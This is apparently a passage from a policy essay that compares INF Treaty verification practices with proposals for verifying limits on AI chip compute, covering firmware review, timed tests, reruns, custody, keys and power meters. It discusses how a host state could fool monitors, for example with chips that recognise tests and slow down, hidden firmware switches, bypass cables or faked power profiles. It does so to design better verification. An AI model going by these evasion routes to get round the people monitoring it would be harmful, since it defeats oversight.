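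Handing over manuals and drawings worked at Votkinsk because the Soviet side could check the manuals against its own measurements of the beam. For a chip, the useful documents are the circuit design and the firmware's source code, which are among the vendor's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly taken much of this material already. That will not reassure vendors much, because official copies would be complete and up to date. More usefully, they suggest that the parties may need to see only the parts of the design that matter for verification, and they note that open designs already exist for some security components.

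Vendors keep replacing firmware, which creates a problem that a scanner's drawings did not. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for roots of trust and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it. The Soviet side had 30 days to study an American neutron detector. If a monitor spent 30 days on a fix for each vulnerability, one after another, a year's fixes would take four and a half years to review. Vendors bundle fixes and reviewers could work in parallel, but a monitor would still often have to choose between approving code it has not studied and leaving a known vulnerability unfixed.

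The INF memorandum let the two sides on site provisionally agree on a different procedure that achieved the same result, and use it until the Special Verification Commission decided. An agreement on chips could allow an urgent firmware fix on the same terms. The risk would be greater, because both sides at Votkinsk could see what a new procedure involved, whereas new firmware could arrive with a hidden switch.

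Manufacturers often burn the first code that a chip runs into permanent memory, so the vendor cannot alter it later. This helps the monitor, but if someone finds a flaw in the code, the only fix is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They also suggest that the host and the monitor could simulate an approved start-up together and record the fingerprints themselves, instead of relying on the vendor's reference values. Of the documents the two sides might exchange, a joint list of fingerprints may be the easiest to agree on, but it is only as reliable as the review of the code behind it.

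### Second instruments and known standards

Power meters could be paired, like the load cells that weighed INF missiles. The host and the monitor would each put a meter on the same cable, and the two readings should agree to within the meters' known errors. Neither side would have to open the other's meter. The practice carries over almost unchanged, but the measurement is less useful, because INF inspectors wanted to know the weight itself, while electricity use is only indirect evidence of what a chip has computed.

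Nobody can connect a second instrument to the computation itself so neatly. The nearest equivalent is to repeat part of the work on other chips, but then it matters where those chips come from.

Testing equipment against an independent standard also carries over. Inspectors tested neutron detectors with a source of known strength. A monitor could similarly give a chip a calculation with a known answer and time how long it takes. This would help check the vendor's claims about the chip's speed, which Baker and colleagues warn might be false.

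Suppose a state declares 1,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but each can actually do 1.25 × 10¹⁵. Over 30 days, the undeclared capacity would allow about 6.5 × 10²³ extra operations, nearly two-thirds of the limit on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A timed test might reveal the difference, unless the chip recognised the test and slowed down. Nuclear measuring equipment could evade a test with a neutron source in the same way, by recognising the test and behaving correctly while it lasted.

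### Opening the container

The most reliable INF check was to open a canister and look inside. For an AI chip, this would mean letting the monitor read the model, its code and its training data, which a host would refuse to do, much as it would refuse to open a warhead.

The memorandum describes a compromise that fits AI better. The Americans needed to check the declared weights and dimensions of the SS-20 but could not watch Soviet staff take one apart. The inspectors chose the missile and searched the enclosure where the work would happen. While the host's staff took the missile out of its canister and separated the stages, the inspectors watched the fence so that nobody could bring anything in or out. They then measured the stages. The combined weight of the two stages and the canister had to match the weight of the loaded canister to within two tonnes. If it did not, the inspectors could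 ask to repeat the weighing with another missile.

A rerun of declared AI work could follow the same pattern. The monitor would pick a random slice of a training run for the jointly guarded computers to repeat. In Baker and colleagues' version, the monitor supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the host controls the room around them, blocking radio signals and making sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

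Even the INF Treaty limited inspectors' right to look inside containers. If inspectors at a missile base could not weigh or measure a container because they had forgotten their equipment, or because it had failed through no fault of the host, the host did not have to show them the inside. An AI agreement could use a similar rule for reruns, to keep a monitor from gaining access through its own faulty equipment. The agreement would then need to prevent a host from causing faults that look accidental.

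### Custody and keys

The guarded room uses the same joint custody as the dual-key store for neutron detectors. This works because the room holds few computers, but it does not extend to the chips that do the ordinary work. Those chips have to run day and night for their owners, whereas detectors could stay locked up for months between inspections. Monitors of the ordinary chips would have to rely on seals, cameras and random visits.

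Seals and inspections would at least let a monitor of AI chips give a definite answer when asked whether anyone has tampered with its data or equipment. Tolk and Zendel report that people often ask this about the IAEA. If the agency has not taken adequate protective measures, they write, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". A monitor of AI chips that started work before the seals and inspections were ready would have to give the same answer.

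Signing data is the nuclear practice that chip makers have already adopted. The mathematics can stay the same, but the vendor normally installs the key. The parties could insist on a fresh key that the vendor has never seen, and Baker and colleagues note that cancelling old keys is a common function of cryptographic systems. However, the new key would still come from a circuit the vendor made.

Certification does not guarantee that a chip's secret keys stay secret. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. A signature sent over the internet by an AI chip is therefore poor evidence by itself, but it is useful if inspectors have counted the chip and know where it is.

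### A vendor that signed nothing

Like chip vendors, the companies that made monitoring instruments were never parties to nuclear treaties. American contractors operated and maintained the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk under a government commander. They worked for the monitoring state and had nothing to sell to the host, whereas a chip vendor may sell to the host, compete with the host's own companies and be subject to the monitoring state's laws.

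*Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, but many of the missiles stood in other countries, and inspections there needed those countries' consent. The INF verification system did not cover missiles that those countries owned, and West Germany separately chose to get rid of its Pershing IA missiles.

A government can compel a vendor under its own law to open its records and admit inspectors, but it has less power over the vendor's foreign suppliers. Nvidia's most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing might need the cooperation of a government that Beijing does not recognise. The INF Treaty's arrangements with allied governments were simpler.

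### The case for the comparison and the case against

The nuclear record is encouraging because states signed and kept treaties without ever fully trusting the instruments. They limited what CargoScan could record, measured its beam, kept the right to open canisters and sent experts when disputes arose, all without proving that the device was trustworthy. The IAEA openly works with a probability of detection rather than certainty. On this view, a monitor can rely on an imperfect chip if there are enough separate checks to make cheating not worth the risk.

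Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the six-layer scheme, made a version of this argument in 2023. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he concluded that verifying AI might be no harder than the verification states had managed in nuclear arms control, provided that they focused on things inspectors can verify, such as chips, and prepared the methods and institutions in advance. Baker and colleagues' later list of unsolved technical problems shows that much of this preparation remains to be done.

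The comparison may mislead because the nuclear successes depended on physical evidence that existed independently of the instrument. An SS-25 had a longer second stage than an SS-20 whether or not CargoScan worked, and plutonium emits neutrons whether or not a detector is present. Forbidden computation leaves no mark as distinctive, since it can run on the same chips as permitted work. Secrecy made the physical evidence unavailable for warhead components, so engineers spent decades on prototypes. The INF Treaty may therefore be the wrong nuclear precedent for trusting chips.

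This problem gets worse over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Belfield the estimate that institutions for AI might take "years or decades" to build, and contrasts it with the pace of AI. The IAEA can look for the same eight kilograms of plutonium every year, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If a forbidden model needed 500 altered chips next year instead of 1,000, the monitor would have to double its sample to keep the same chance of finding one.

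Supporters can answer that computing also has physical traces, though less revealing ones. Inspectors can count chips, chips draw power, and Scher and Thiergart consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports another parallel in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of chemical weapons, much as a chip agreement would control an ingredient of AI. These points support counting and tracking chips, but they are much weaker evidence that a chip's report about its own work is true.

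*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reviews Hickey (2024), who draws a more constructive lesson from the INF Treaty. Hickey argues that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 happened to differ in length, but engineers would have to build a difference into AI systems deliberately, and it should be one that a software update cannot remove. Scher and Thiergart's slow links between groups of chips come close to this, since an inspector can check a cable without trusting the processor at its end.

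Another objection is that experts have no accepted way to predict from an AI model's internals whether it will cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this gap with nuclear measurement. The gap affects which rules to choose more than whether instruments can be trusted. INF inspectors checked the length of a missile stage and left it to the negotiators to decide whether banning that missile made anyone safer. Inspectors could likewise check a limit on chip-hours without predicting what a model might do, though it could turn out to be the wrong limit.

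Nuclear authentication practices seem to carry over less well to the reports a chip generates about its own work than to the procedures around the chip, such as custody, sampling, reruns and dispute resolution. This is a reason to consider moving the measuring instrument out of the chip entirely.

### A small separate device

Most of the objections to a vendor's chip are much weaker for a power meter on a cable. A meter can be made without an advanced factory or trade secrets. It can have a single function, so the INF rule on functions would be easy to apply. A 1970s processor would be fast enough to run it. If a meter cost $100, destroying 3,000 of them would cost $300,000, compared with $90 million for 3,000 chips.

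Metering also avoids the problem of a backdoor in every unit, because each side can design and build its own meter and both can sit on the same cable, like the two load cells. A flaw in every meter of one design would show up as a disagreement with the other design. Two rival AI chips cannot be checked this way, because they cannot both perform one and the same piece of work.

The meter cannot measure the computation itself. Baker and colleagues expect monitoring from outside the chip to be most useful where a fairly large error is acceptable. If a monitor can account for a data centre's work to within 5 percent, and the centre has 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the uncertainty covers 5,000 chips. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. Better meters would not shrink this margin much, because most of it comes from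 not knowing how efficiently the declared work should run.

Devices that read the data itself would reveal more, but they are not small. According to Baker and colleagues, the links between individual AI chips carry on the order of a terabyte a second, and those between servers about a tenth as much. A tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk every one to ten seconds, so any practical tap would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passed. Tapping the fastest links would mean modifying Nvidia's proprietary connections, which would involve the vendor again. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the tap would also need the keys.

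Separate devices also have a custody problem. A host could run a second power cable around the meter, just as it could have put shielding in front of a neutron detector. Using one device per chip would mean sealing and inspecting millions of devices. One per rack would be easier to guard but would give less detailed measurements.

The host has a reason to object to even the simplest meter, because rapid changes in a chip's power use can reveal information about what it is processing. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* lists AI accelerators among the attractive targets for this kind of extraction. The INF negotiators addressed a similar worry at Magna by agreeing that X-ray images could be no sharper than 10 millimetres. Negotiators could similarly limit a meter to, say, one reading a minute. This would make the host's model safer, but it would also make it easier for a cheat to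 imitate the power use of legitimate work.
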